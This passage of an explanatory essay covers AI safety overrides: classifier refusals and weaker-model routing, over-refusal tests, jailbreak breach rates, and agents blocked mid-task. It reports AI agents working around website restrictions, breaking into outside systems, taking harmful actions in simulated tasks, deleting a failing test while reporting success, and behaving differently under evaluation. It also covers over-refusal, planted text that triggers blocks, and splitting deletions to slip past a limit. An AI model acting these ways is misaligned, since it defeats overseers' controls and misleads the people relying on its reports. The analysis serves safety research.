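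After a switch, Anthropic's system also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, if the developer has left the fallback on. This avoids a predictable refusal on every turn, but a single false trigger can move the student's next question, perhaps about statistics, to a weaker model. In Claude's own apps, the conversation stays with the second model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Even then, the original question can trigger another switch unless the user edits it.

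The backup model can run out of capacity, as Waymo's remote assistants did in the San Francisco power cut. If it is overloaded, Anthropic's system returns the refusal instead. A developer whose fallback worked in testing may therefore still see outright refusals when demand is high.

Refusals are also easy to miss in automated work. The system returns them as successful responses, so software that checks only for errors doesn't detect them. If a hospital used a model to summarise 10,000 records overnight, a refused record would be marked as a success but have no summary.

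### Blocked names in ChatGPT

Word rules are the crudest of these layers, and one became public in late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Its answer broke off at the name, and an error message appeared. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor.

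ChatGPT had earlier made up accusations against both Turley and Hood, so blocking their names had an obvious purpose. A rule that stops the answer at a person's name works every time, unlike training the model not to invent things about him. But OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could write the name again within days.

Even when the rule worked as designed, it blocked not only the false accusations but also true statements about the same man and anything about other people who shared his name. A user who asked for a summary of a long document could lose the rest of the answer because the name appeared once in a footnote.

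### How token masking changes an answer

Masking looks gentler than a cut because the answer always reaches its end. Suppose a shop forbids its chatbot to name competitors, and a customer asks where to find the cheapest kettle. The model has two likely openings:

- Opening A, "The cheapest shop is", has a probability of 0.9. The model then names a competitor 99% of the time, so only 1% of its endings obey the rule.
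- Opening B, "I can only compare our own kettles", has a probability of 0.1, and 90% of its endings obey the rule.

If the model wrote many complete answers and the shop kept only the valid ones, the shares would be

A and valid: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

B and valid: 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090

Opening A would account for 0.009 out of 0.099, or about 9% of the valid answers.

With masking, by contrast, the model picks opening A 90% of the time, because neither opening contains a forbidden name. The mask then removes every competitor's name, so the model has to finish the sentence with whatever is left, such as the shop's own name. The customer reads that this shop is the cheapest, which may well be false. The mask raises the share of conversations in which the model completes opening A within the rules from under 1% to 90%.

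The correct probability for each next token takes account of where that token leads. Let V(text) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a piece of text, ends with a valid answer. Then

correct probability = model's probability × V(text with the token) / V(text without it)

For opening A this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, again about 9%. Masking in effect replaces V with 1 for every token the rule still permits. This does no harm if all the permitted tokens are equally likely to end well, which is nearly true when a program forces a date into a standard format. The distortion grows as the openings differ more in their chances of ending well.

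Calculating V exactly would mean following every possible ending. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), by Kanghee Park and colleagues, analyses the distortion and proposes a correction that needs less computation, for text that has to follow a formal grammar, such as computer code. The algorithm records which openings have led to dead ends and makes them less likely in later samples, so its estimate improves as it generates more. Another solution is to generate whole answers and throw away the invalid ones. This gives exactly the right proportions, but in the example it takes about ten attempts per valid answer.

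Like the one-step filter that made Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone shake, masking checks only the next step, so it lets the system go right up to the limit and then forces a large correction.

### Measuring benefit and cost together

Developers of classifiers face a trade-off between letting harmful answers through, blocking harmless requests, and using extra computation. The best published measurements come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should block and allow. The classifiers in the published studies targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

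On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's website, the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic reported that the share of artificial attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both drawbacks. They replaced the input classifier with one that evaluates the answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless only in isolation. Evaluating every exchange this closely takes a lot of compute, so they added a lighter first check. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about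 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single alarm ends the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average of 16 consecutive scores. Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +12, on a scale where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Judged alone, the +12 token would almost certainly be harmful, but the average is about −2, or an 11% chance of harm.

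They also changed how training treats the opening of an answer. The same harmless first paragraph can precede harmful or harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%. Their method gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and react only when the harm begins, which should make cutoffs fewer and later.

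Hired testers tried to get past each version. In the table below, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation compared with older design (%) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Answer read alongside question | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
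| Two-stage check | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The saving in computation is convincing. The older design added roughly a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, whereas the final one adds about 1%.

The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final rate is about a third lower than that. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two-stage check that came before it.

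The breach rates are based on very few breaches. Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have expected fewer than two, so these figures can't show that the final system is stronger than the two-stage one. Even at the older design's rate, testers would have found at most one breach about 12% of the time, if attempts were independent. In 1,736 hours of testing, they found no single method that worked on all eight questions, which is better evidence of the final system's strength.

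A 0.05% refusal rate doesn't measure how often a refusal is wrong. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous and the system catches all of them. It refuses 500 requests, so 490 of those refusals are wrong. A filter for rare dangers can therefore have a very low overall error rate even when nearly all of its refusals are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each missed request could lead to, and for weapons of this kind it may well be.

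Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic without blocking it. This is a safe way to count would-be refusals, but it can't show how people would react to them.

### Routing to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has much broader classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than an outright refusal. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

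The average was misleading for biologists because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That is a reasonable defence of routing, since a delay would have left the pharmacology student with only the weaker model for every subject, but it is less persuasive for someone who chose Fable 5 for biology.

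In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 now mostly handles questions about symptoms or lab results itself, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses them.

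Anthropic describes the remaining false triggers as a safety margin, meaning probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution, much like the half metre that the cart keeps from the wall. The margin can also be wider when the danger is greater. Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity for the more capable Fable 5.1, although it also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

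Anthropic charges developers for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output. It charges if the refusal concerns biology, the development of rival AI models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which Anthropic says are the categories with few false positives. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity or general harms, which suggests that it expects more false positives there.

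Comparing Fable with Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for approved users, directly measures how much those safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for version 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Since the weights are identical, the safeguards explain the gap better than a difference in ability could.

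The benefit is harder to measure on the same scale. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a classifier Anthropic added in July 2026 blocked one known method of attack in over 99% of cases. However, attackers can change methods. The fallback model also needs protection. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that model. Requests are routed there partly because an attacker who succeeds gains less than they would from the stronger model, but they still gain something.

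Routing can also mislead users about which model they are using. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, many users thought it had become less intelligent. An outside tester found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users at first. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives (quoted in Willison, 2026). Within days of the launch, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It warned that making the safeguards visible would mean more false positives for a while (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Visibility is probably worth the extra false positives, because users who don't know a safeguard has triggered may trust a weaker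 answer too much, and a notice lets them rephrase the question or consult someone else.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the Fable version. The published fallback rules name Fable 5 and 5.1, and 5.2 presumably follows similar ones. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Verifying applicants helps because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question in the same words, and no classifier can then tell them apart from the text alone.

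### Testing for over-refusal

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal and have built tests for it. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench, from 2024, takes the same approach with about 80,000 prompts that a language model helped to write.

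These tests are good for comparing models, but they don't measure how often users are refused, because every safe prompt in them is close to the boundary and most real requests are nowhere near it. A system could refuse a fifth of such prompts and only one real request in a thousand. The average refusal rate over all traffic can also be low while one group of users, such as toxicologists, is refused constantly. Developers therefore need to measure refusals on both the tests and real traffic, and to break down the traffic results by subject.

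Most published tests also examine one message at a time, so they miss the effects of a refusal on the rest of the conversation.

### Refusals that hurt the user

Cutting off a conversation does little harm to a student, but it can hurt someone in distress. A person who writes about wanting to die and gets an error message loses the conversation just as they ask for help. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most described good experiences, but some had felt rejected when a safety message interrupted them at a vulnerable moment. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, or whether the interruptions harmed anyone.

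The filter may still have correctly detected something dangerous in the conversation. The reply should leave out methods of self-harm, but it can still be kind, ask whether the person is safe now, and give the number of a crisis line. A layer that can only block removes this help along with the dangerous information. However, a model that keeps talking may say something that makes matters worse. A router can send the conversation to a more careful model instead of a less capable one. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations with signs of acute distress to one of its reasoning models, which take longer over an answer.

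Someone other than the user can also cause a refusal. Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic notes. An attacker could put such text where other people's assistants will read it. Those people would lose their answers or be switched to a weaker model without knowing why. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack.

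A lower trigger threshold makes such attacks easier, and a designer who counts only the harmful answers blocked will miss this. The attacks do less damage if the system sets aside the suspicious document and tells the user which one it was, instead of refusing the whole conversation.

### Answering safely instead of stopping

OpenAI introduced a different approach, safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to answer fully if a request seemed harmless and refuse if it didn't. Safe-completion training is based on the answer instead, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules and penalizing unsafe content according to how serious it is. If a user asked about venom, such a model could explain how venom research led to captopril and leave out laboratory steps for handling toxins.

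Safe completions suit dual-use questions, where the user's intention is unclear but a general explanation would be safe whoever asked. OpenAI reported that the new model was both safer and more helpful on such questions than one trained to refuse, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. The drawback is that the safety judgement is still part of the learned policy. If an unusual prompt causes the model to make errors, that judgement may fail too, and there is no separate check. Safe completions can reduce how often an outside layer has to act, but they can't replace it where a single failure would be catastrophic.

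Pandya and colleagues' recovery-based guardrail sits outside the model but does not rely on refusal. It predicts failures from the AI system's internal representation of the situation and learns, through reinforcement learning, to find a way back to safety. The same guardrail can be used with different models.

Pandya and colleagues criticise ordinary guardrails for relying on labelled examples and human-written criteria, which may not cover new hazards. But their own guardrail is also learned, so it could make mistakes in situations unlike those in its training data. A guardrail for the student's question would also need to predict what a reader might do with an answer months later, and no simulator can provide training data for that.

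Recovery is therefore more promising for agents that spend money or control machines than for conversation. In conversation, the practical choice is between a careful partial answer and a fuller answer from a weaker model. The student would probably prefer the partial answer. A company worried about a determined attacker has good reason to want the weaker model's answer as well, since it doesn't depend on the stronger model's judgement.

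## Agents interrupted or blocked in the middle of a task

A student whose chatbot stops halfway through an explanation can ask again. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a database or a web browser. Recovery is harder when a block stops an agent mid-task, because it may already have changed files, moved records or sent messages, and other people may depend on the result.

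An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a database command, and software outside the model runs it. The result then joins the text that the model reads before it writes the next call. If an override blocks the call, a message about the block joins that text instead:

next action = policy(task, earlier actions and results, block message)

The cart in the earlier examples kept proposing the same step because it kept getting the same observation. A blocked agent's observation changes to include the message, so the agent can react. It may stop or look for a way around the block.

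### A migration stopped between two steps

Suppose a company tells an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies all the records and then tries to delete the originals, but a rule blocks any command that deletes more than 100 records without approval.

The rule is sensible, since a mistaken bulk deletion could destroy the company's data. But every customer is now in both databases, and if the billing program reads both that night, it will charge everyone twice. Customers would have been fine if the agent had finished the job or never started it. The agent can't undo its work either, because the rule also blocks it from deleting the 10,000 new copies.

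The agent can respond in several ways:

| Response | In the migration | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | It tells the database team that there are two copies and that billing runs tonight | Nobody reads the report in time |
| Wait | It asks for approval and pauses | Customers change their details in one copy only |
| Retry | It sends the same command again | The rule blocks it again, or a command that had in fact worked runs twice |
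| Take another route | It deletes the records 100 at a time | The new route defeats the purpose of the rule |
| Finish without mentioning the obstacle | It reports that the migration is complete | The company learns about the duplicates from angry customers |

Taking another route is sometimes right. If a disk is full, the agent can reasonably save to another disk it has permission to use. A full disk is a fault, but somebody chose the deletion limit, and an agent should not reverse that decision by itself. The two can look the same to the agent, since "Access denied" may mean that a password has expired or that the agent is not allowed access.

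When an agent is blocked in the middle of a task, stopping and reporting is usually the best response if someone can act on the report before harm occurs. It may not be enough if, for example, the agent is blocked at three in the morning and billing is due at four.

### Interrupting the reasoning itself

An interruption can also arrive before the agent acts, while the model is still working out what to do. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026), using reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They chose open-weight models because commercial services don't let outsiders intervene in the middle of a model's reasoning. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The tasks included programming problems and math problems, which ranged from school word problems to the American Invitational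 Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition.

For each problem, the researchers let the model finish and recorded its reasoning. Then they cut it off after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue. They measured how often the final answer was correct and how much the model wrote after the cut.

| Interruption | What the researchers inserted | Typical failure |
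|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes with the start of a final answer | The model goes on reasoning inside its answer |
| Request to hurry | A message asking for an answer as soon as possible | The model drops its reasoning and guesses |
| Changed instructions | A correction to the problem | The model disregards the correction |

Accuracy was generally higher the later a hard stop came. But early stops on the harder tasks could make the final answer up to ten times longer than usual, because the model moved its reasoning into the answer. In programming tasks, it often reasoned in code comments. One program included the remark "So I'm stuck again" in a long argument about road networks.

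The reasoning therefore continued after the marker, outside the part labelled as reasoning. Shutting down the process would stop the reasoning but leave the user with no answer.

Forcing a model to answer before it works through a problem is also risky. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. Made to answer at once, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, gave Caroline's age as 12, then worked through the steps and got the correct answer, 24. A reader can ignore the 12, but if an agent's first output is a command, the software may run it before the correction appears.

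Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. For example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery player who had won a prize had won the grand prize. It had worked out that 115 draws win a prize and one of them wins the grand prize, which gives a chance of 1 in 115. The request to hurry arrived while it was checking its count, and it then gave a wrong answer.

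Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space. They attribute over 90% of the new errors to panic when the request came at the 30% mark. They also attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to it. By either measure, most of the damage came from models that stopped thinking almost completely when a somewhat shorter check would have been enough. Requests at the 90% mark sometimes backfired because the model used more words responding to them than it would have needed to finish.

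Changed instructions reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when the change came late. In one programming problem, a correction raised the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1, and the model went back and forth between the original statement and the correction. About 80% of the errors after such changes came from this kind of self-doubt, in which the model treated the update as doubtful and failed to use it, even though it had been instructed to expect updates. GPT-OSS did this much less than the other models.

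After the update, the researchers inserted a sentence in the model's own voice stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on AIME and in programming. With the added sentence, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning on the programming problems, whereas discarding the work at the 90% mark and starting again would take about 190%.

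Some doubt about mid-task instructions is useful, however, because an agent reads web pages and files written by strangers, who can also write "this update comes from the user". Software outside the model should therefore check who sent an update before adding that sentence to it.

These experiments used no tools and only one interruption per problem, so they don't show how often an agent would leave a database half-migrated. The models are also much weaker than the best agents of late 2026. Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix the problem, since a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed no clear advantage over smaller ones when asked to hurry. Training a model to reason briefly may not help either. When prompted to keep its reasoning compact, Qwen3-8B panicked on 13.1% of AIME runs after a request to hurry at the 30% mark, compared with 3.8% when it reasoned normally.

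### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did when it ran into restrictions on real websites. In most cases, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In others, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

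Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. Southern reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). According to IANS, the disclosure led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems (*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

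The report collects cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude respects a restriction. If agents met 10,000 restrictions and worked around ten, a report on the failures would include those ten cases and none of the 9,990 in which the agents stopped. Even that low rate could produce many workarounds at a company that runs millions of tasks.

The small impact was also partly luck, because an agent that works around a restriction may have no information about what the restriction protects. Cutting off web access is a stronger remedy than instructing the model not to misbehave, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But it also makes the tests less like ordinary use, where agents need the web.

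More serious harm occurred in four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one incident, according to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet investigated that case as thoroughly as the others, so it's unclear how much the inability to abort contributed, but an agent that can't end a task can't use the safest response available.

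Anthropic later built a simulated task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, so the right response was to give up. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in about 30%, which is still high given that they could have declined to finish the task.

### Leaving the obstacle out of the report

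An agent can also obey a block but fail to report it. In the migration, for example, it might leave the originals alone, as the rule requires, and then report success. This does less direct damage than working around the rule, but the user won't know that part of the task is unfinished.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for similar behaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. A language model used detailed written criteria to check each session for "overselling", in which the agent made its work sound more complete or certain than it was. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

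Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. At the higher rate, a developer who ran ten sessions a day would see a severe case about once every five or six working days. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported that it had converted the tests. Its report left out the deletion, which its private reasoning had mentioned.

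Overselling includes more than failing to mention obstacles, so these percentages don't measure how often agents hide that they were blocked. The gap between the two collections is also hard to interpret, because the users, tasks and models differed. But the agents were doing real work, which makes the figures more useful than most laboratory results.

Laboratory tests may exaggerate the problem. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted performance in opposite directions.

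An agent may try to get around an "access denied" message if it thinks the message is part of a puzzle, even though it would stop if it knew it was on a customer's server. The workaround can still do harm, as the four incidents show, because an agent can mistake a real server for a puzzle.

### Giving a reason and a permitted next step

An agent that receives only "access denied" has to guess why the block exists and what it may do instead. For the migration, a better message would be "Deleting more than 100 customer records needs approval from the database team. Leave both databases unchanged, switch billing to the old database only, and request approval." The agent then has no reason to treat the block as a fault, and it has a way to prevent the double charges.

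There is some evidence that giving a model reasons to stop makes it more likely to do so. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed it to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, however, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

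An explicit message from the override should therefore work better than hints, although these replays tested signs in the surroundings, not block messages. The advice on a permitted next step has less direct support. It rests mainly on the case of the model that couldn't abort its task and on how badly models did when no permitted solution existed.

Explaining why an action was blocked can also help an agent get around the rule. If the message gives the limit as 100 records, the agent can infer that deletions in batches of 100 would get through. To prevent this, the message can leave out the number, or the rule can count all the deletions in a task together. Companies already give some reasons. According to Willison, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that flagged requests to Fable 5 through its developer interface would return a reason for the refusal.

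The software that runs the tools can report blocked calls to the user without relying on the model, since it has a record of every one and can attach the list to the agent's final message. A user who reads "migration complete" above "1 blocked command: bulk deletion" at least knows what to check. Long tasks may produce dozens of harmless blocks, though, so the software would need to pick out the ones that left work undone.

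### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work at a known point, and a rollback restores it. In the migration, the company could save the new database before the agent starts. If the rule then blocks the deletion, a trusted program restores the saved, empty version, and billing finds each customer only once. That program serves as a backup controller and needs its own permission to remove the copies, because the rule would stop the agent from removing them.

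For long tasks, someone has to decide how often to save. Suppose saving takes c minutes and interruptions come every M minutes on average. With a checkpoint every T minutes, an interruption wastes about half an interval of work, so the share of time lost is roughly

c/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work the agent has to repeat. The sum is smallest when T = √(2cM), a formula that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974 for programs on unreliable machines. If saving takes 1 minute and interruptions come every 200 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, and the agent spends about 5% of its time saving and 5% repeating work.

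The formula measures only time, so it leaves out the difference between repeating a calculation and sending an email twice. A rollback cannot recall the email. Irreversible actions should come last or wait for approval.

A rollback also has to restore the agent's context. If the software restores the database but not the conversation, the agent still reads that it has copied 10,000 records, and it may delete the originals, which are now the only ones left. Outdated memory likewise makes a controller push the wrong way after an override. Deleting everything after the checkpoint from the conversation would fix the agent's outdated memory, but it would also remove the block message, so the agent might trigger the same block again. The software should restore the earlier conversation and add a note about the block.

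It is often better to arrange the work so that every stopping point is safe. The agent could copy the records while billing reads only the old database. After a check that no recent changes are missing, a single command would switch billing to the new database. The agent would then ask to delete the originals. If that deletion were blocked, the company would use some extra storage space, but nobody would be charged twice.

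### Failing before working around

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it opened it to public consultation.

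The rule that restrictions take priority over tasks spares agents from deciding case by case whether a task is important enough to justify a workaround. An agent is in a poor position to judge this because it knows its task in detail but often knows little about why the restriction exists. The rule will sometimes stop a task because of a pointless restriction, but this usually does little harm, since a person can lift the restriction and start the task again.

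There is no evidence yet on how well models would follow the rule. Training that rewards only finished tasks discourages them from following it, so a developer who adopts the rule also has to reward honest failure.

The rule also needs to define "fail" for half-finished work. An agent that stops after copying the records has obeyed the rule, but the customers still get two bills. A car's fallback has to end in a stable stopped state, and an agent's failure needs something similar, such as restoring a checkpoint or promptly alerting someone who can repair the damage.

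Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an override of this kind in the company's own test environments. A classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The system then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task ends, the model can't look for another route. This suits a test, because no customer depends on the unfinished work. In a live migration, the alert would have to reach someone before the billing program ran.

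## When an override lowers total risk

A false alarm in one of Anthropic's test environments wastes little more than a run, but on a public road it can injure someone. Whether an override is worth having on the road depends on how often it acts, how often it is right, and how much harm follows when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Adding up the harm

An override leaves three kinds of harm:

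harm with the override = missed dangers + harm left after correct interventions + harm from false triggers

Suppose that n dangers arise per million kilometres, and that each would do harm H if nothing intervened. The override catches a share c of them and reduces the harm of each to R. It also produces F false triggers, each with a probability q of causing harm K. Then

harm with the override = n(1 − c)H + ncR + FqK

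Without the override, the harm is nH, where n is the number of dangers and H is the harm from each. The numbers in the table are invented. In the basic case, a driving policy meets two dangers per million kilometres, each with a harm of 100. The override catches 80% of them and reduces the harm from each of those to 20. Over the same distance, it also triggers falsely 500 times, with a 1% chance each time of causing a harm of 10.

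| Case | Missed dangers | Left after correct interventions | False triggers | Total with override | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 40 | 32 | 50 | 122 | 200 |
| Reliance on the override doubles the dangers | 80 | 64 | 50 | 194 | 200 |
| More sensitive: 90% caught, 1,500 false triggers | 20 | 36 | 150 | 206 | 200 |
| Better policy: 0.5 dangers instead of 2 | 10 | 8 | 50 | 68 | 50 |

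In the basic case, fewer than two of the roughly 500 triggers respond to a real danger, yet the override cuts total harm by 39%. A high proportion of false triggers therefore doesn't prove that an override is harmful. The override lowers total harm as long as

nc(H − R) > FqK

In the basic case, the left side is 128 and the right side is 50, so the override would break even at 1,280 false triggers.

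Reliance on the override almost eliminates the gain. A policy that trained behind the override may propose more dangerous actions, and a human driver may pay less attention. As the last row shows, an override that helps a poor policy can also make a good one more dangerous, because there are fewer dangers to catch but just as many false triggers. Engineers who improve the policy therefore need to recheck the override's threshold.

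The sum leaves out failed tasks unless someone assigns them a harm value. It also doesn't show who is hurt. When a car brakes unnecessarily, the people behind it bear most of the risk, while correct braking mostly benefits other people.

### Automatic emergency braking

The best field data are on automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states. Cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 55% fewer such crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. The overall reduction grew from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026)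 reports that a study of General Motors cars found a similar reduction of 57% for injury crashes.

Pedestrian AEB did much less. It reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%.

Some of the benefit comes from warning the driver, since every car with AEB in the PARTS study also had forward collision warning. An older study, *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), found that warnings alone cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and warnings with AEB cut them by 50%. If the cars were otherwise comparable, adding automatic braking prevented about a third of the crashes that would have happened with warnings alone.

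Estimates like PARTS's have a weakness that matters for net risk. The researchers didn't know how far each car had driven, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of exposure. In simplified form, the estimate is

reduction = 1 − (A₁/B₁) / (A₀/B₀)

A is the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead, and B is the number of times another vehicle hit the car from behind. The subscript is 1 for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without. The method assumes that AEB doesn't affect B, but a false stop would cause that kind of crash.

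Suppose that cars without AEB have 100 crashes into the vehicle ahead and are hit from behind 100 times. AEB halves the crashes into the vehicle ahead to 50, but false braking raises the crashes from behind to 120. The formula then gives a reduction of 1 − (50/120)/(100/100), or 58%. The true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50%, so the extra crashes from behind make AEB look more effective than it is.

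Cicchino found that cars with both warnings and automatic emergency braking were struck from behind 20% more often, although a simpler system that worked only at low speed reduced such crashes by 12%. The combined total of front and rear crashes still fell. If there were 100 of each to begin with, 50 fewer at the front and 20 more at the rear would leave 170 instead of 200.

Those crashes happened between 2010 and 2014. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the assumption using mileage data from 8.6 million newer vehicles. AEB was associated with an equal or lower rate of being struck from behind. The check covered only small SUVs and pickups, but for those vehicles it is good evidence that false braking no longer cancels much of AEB's benefit.

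None of these studies measures how often AEB brakes when there is no hazard, because most false stops cause no crash and leave no police report. They also record whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off.

### The US rule on emergency braking

NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 that sets minimum performance for AEB on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, detect pedestrians by day and night, and apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

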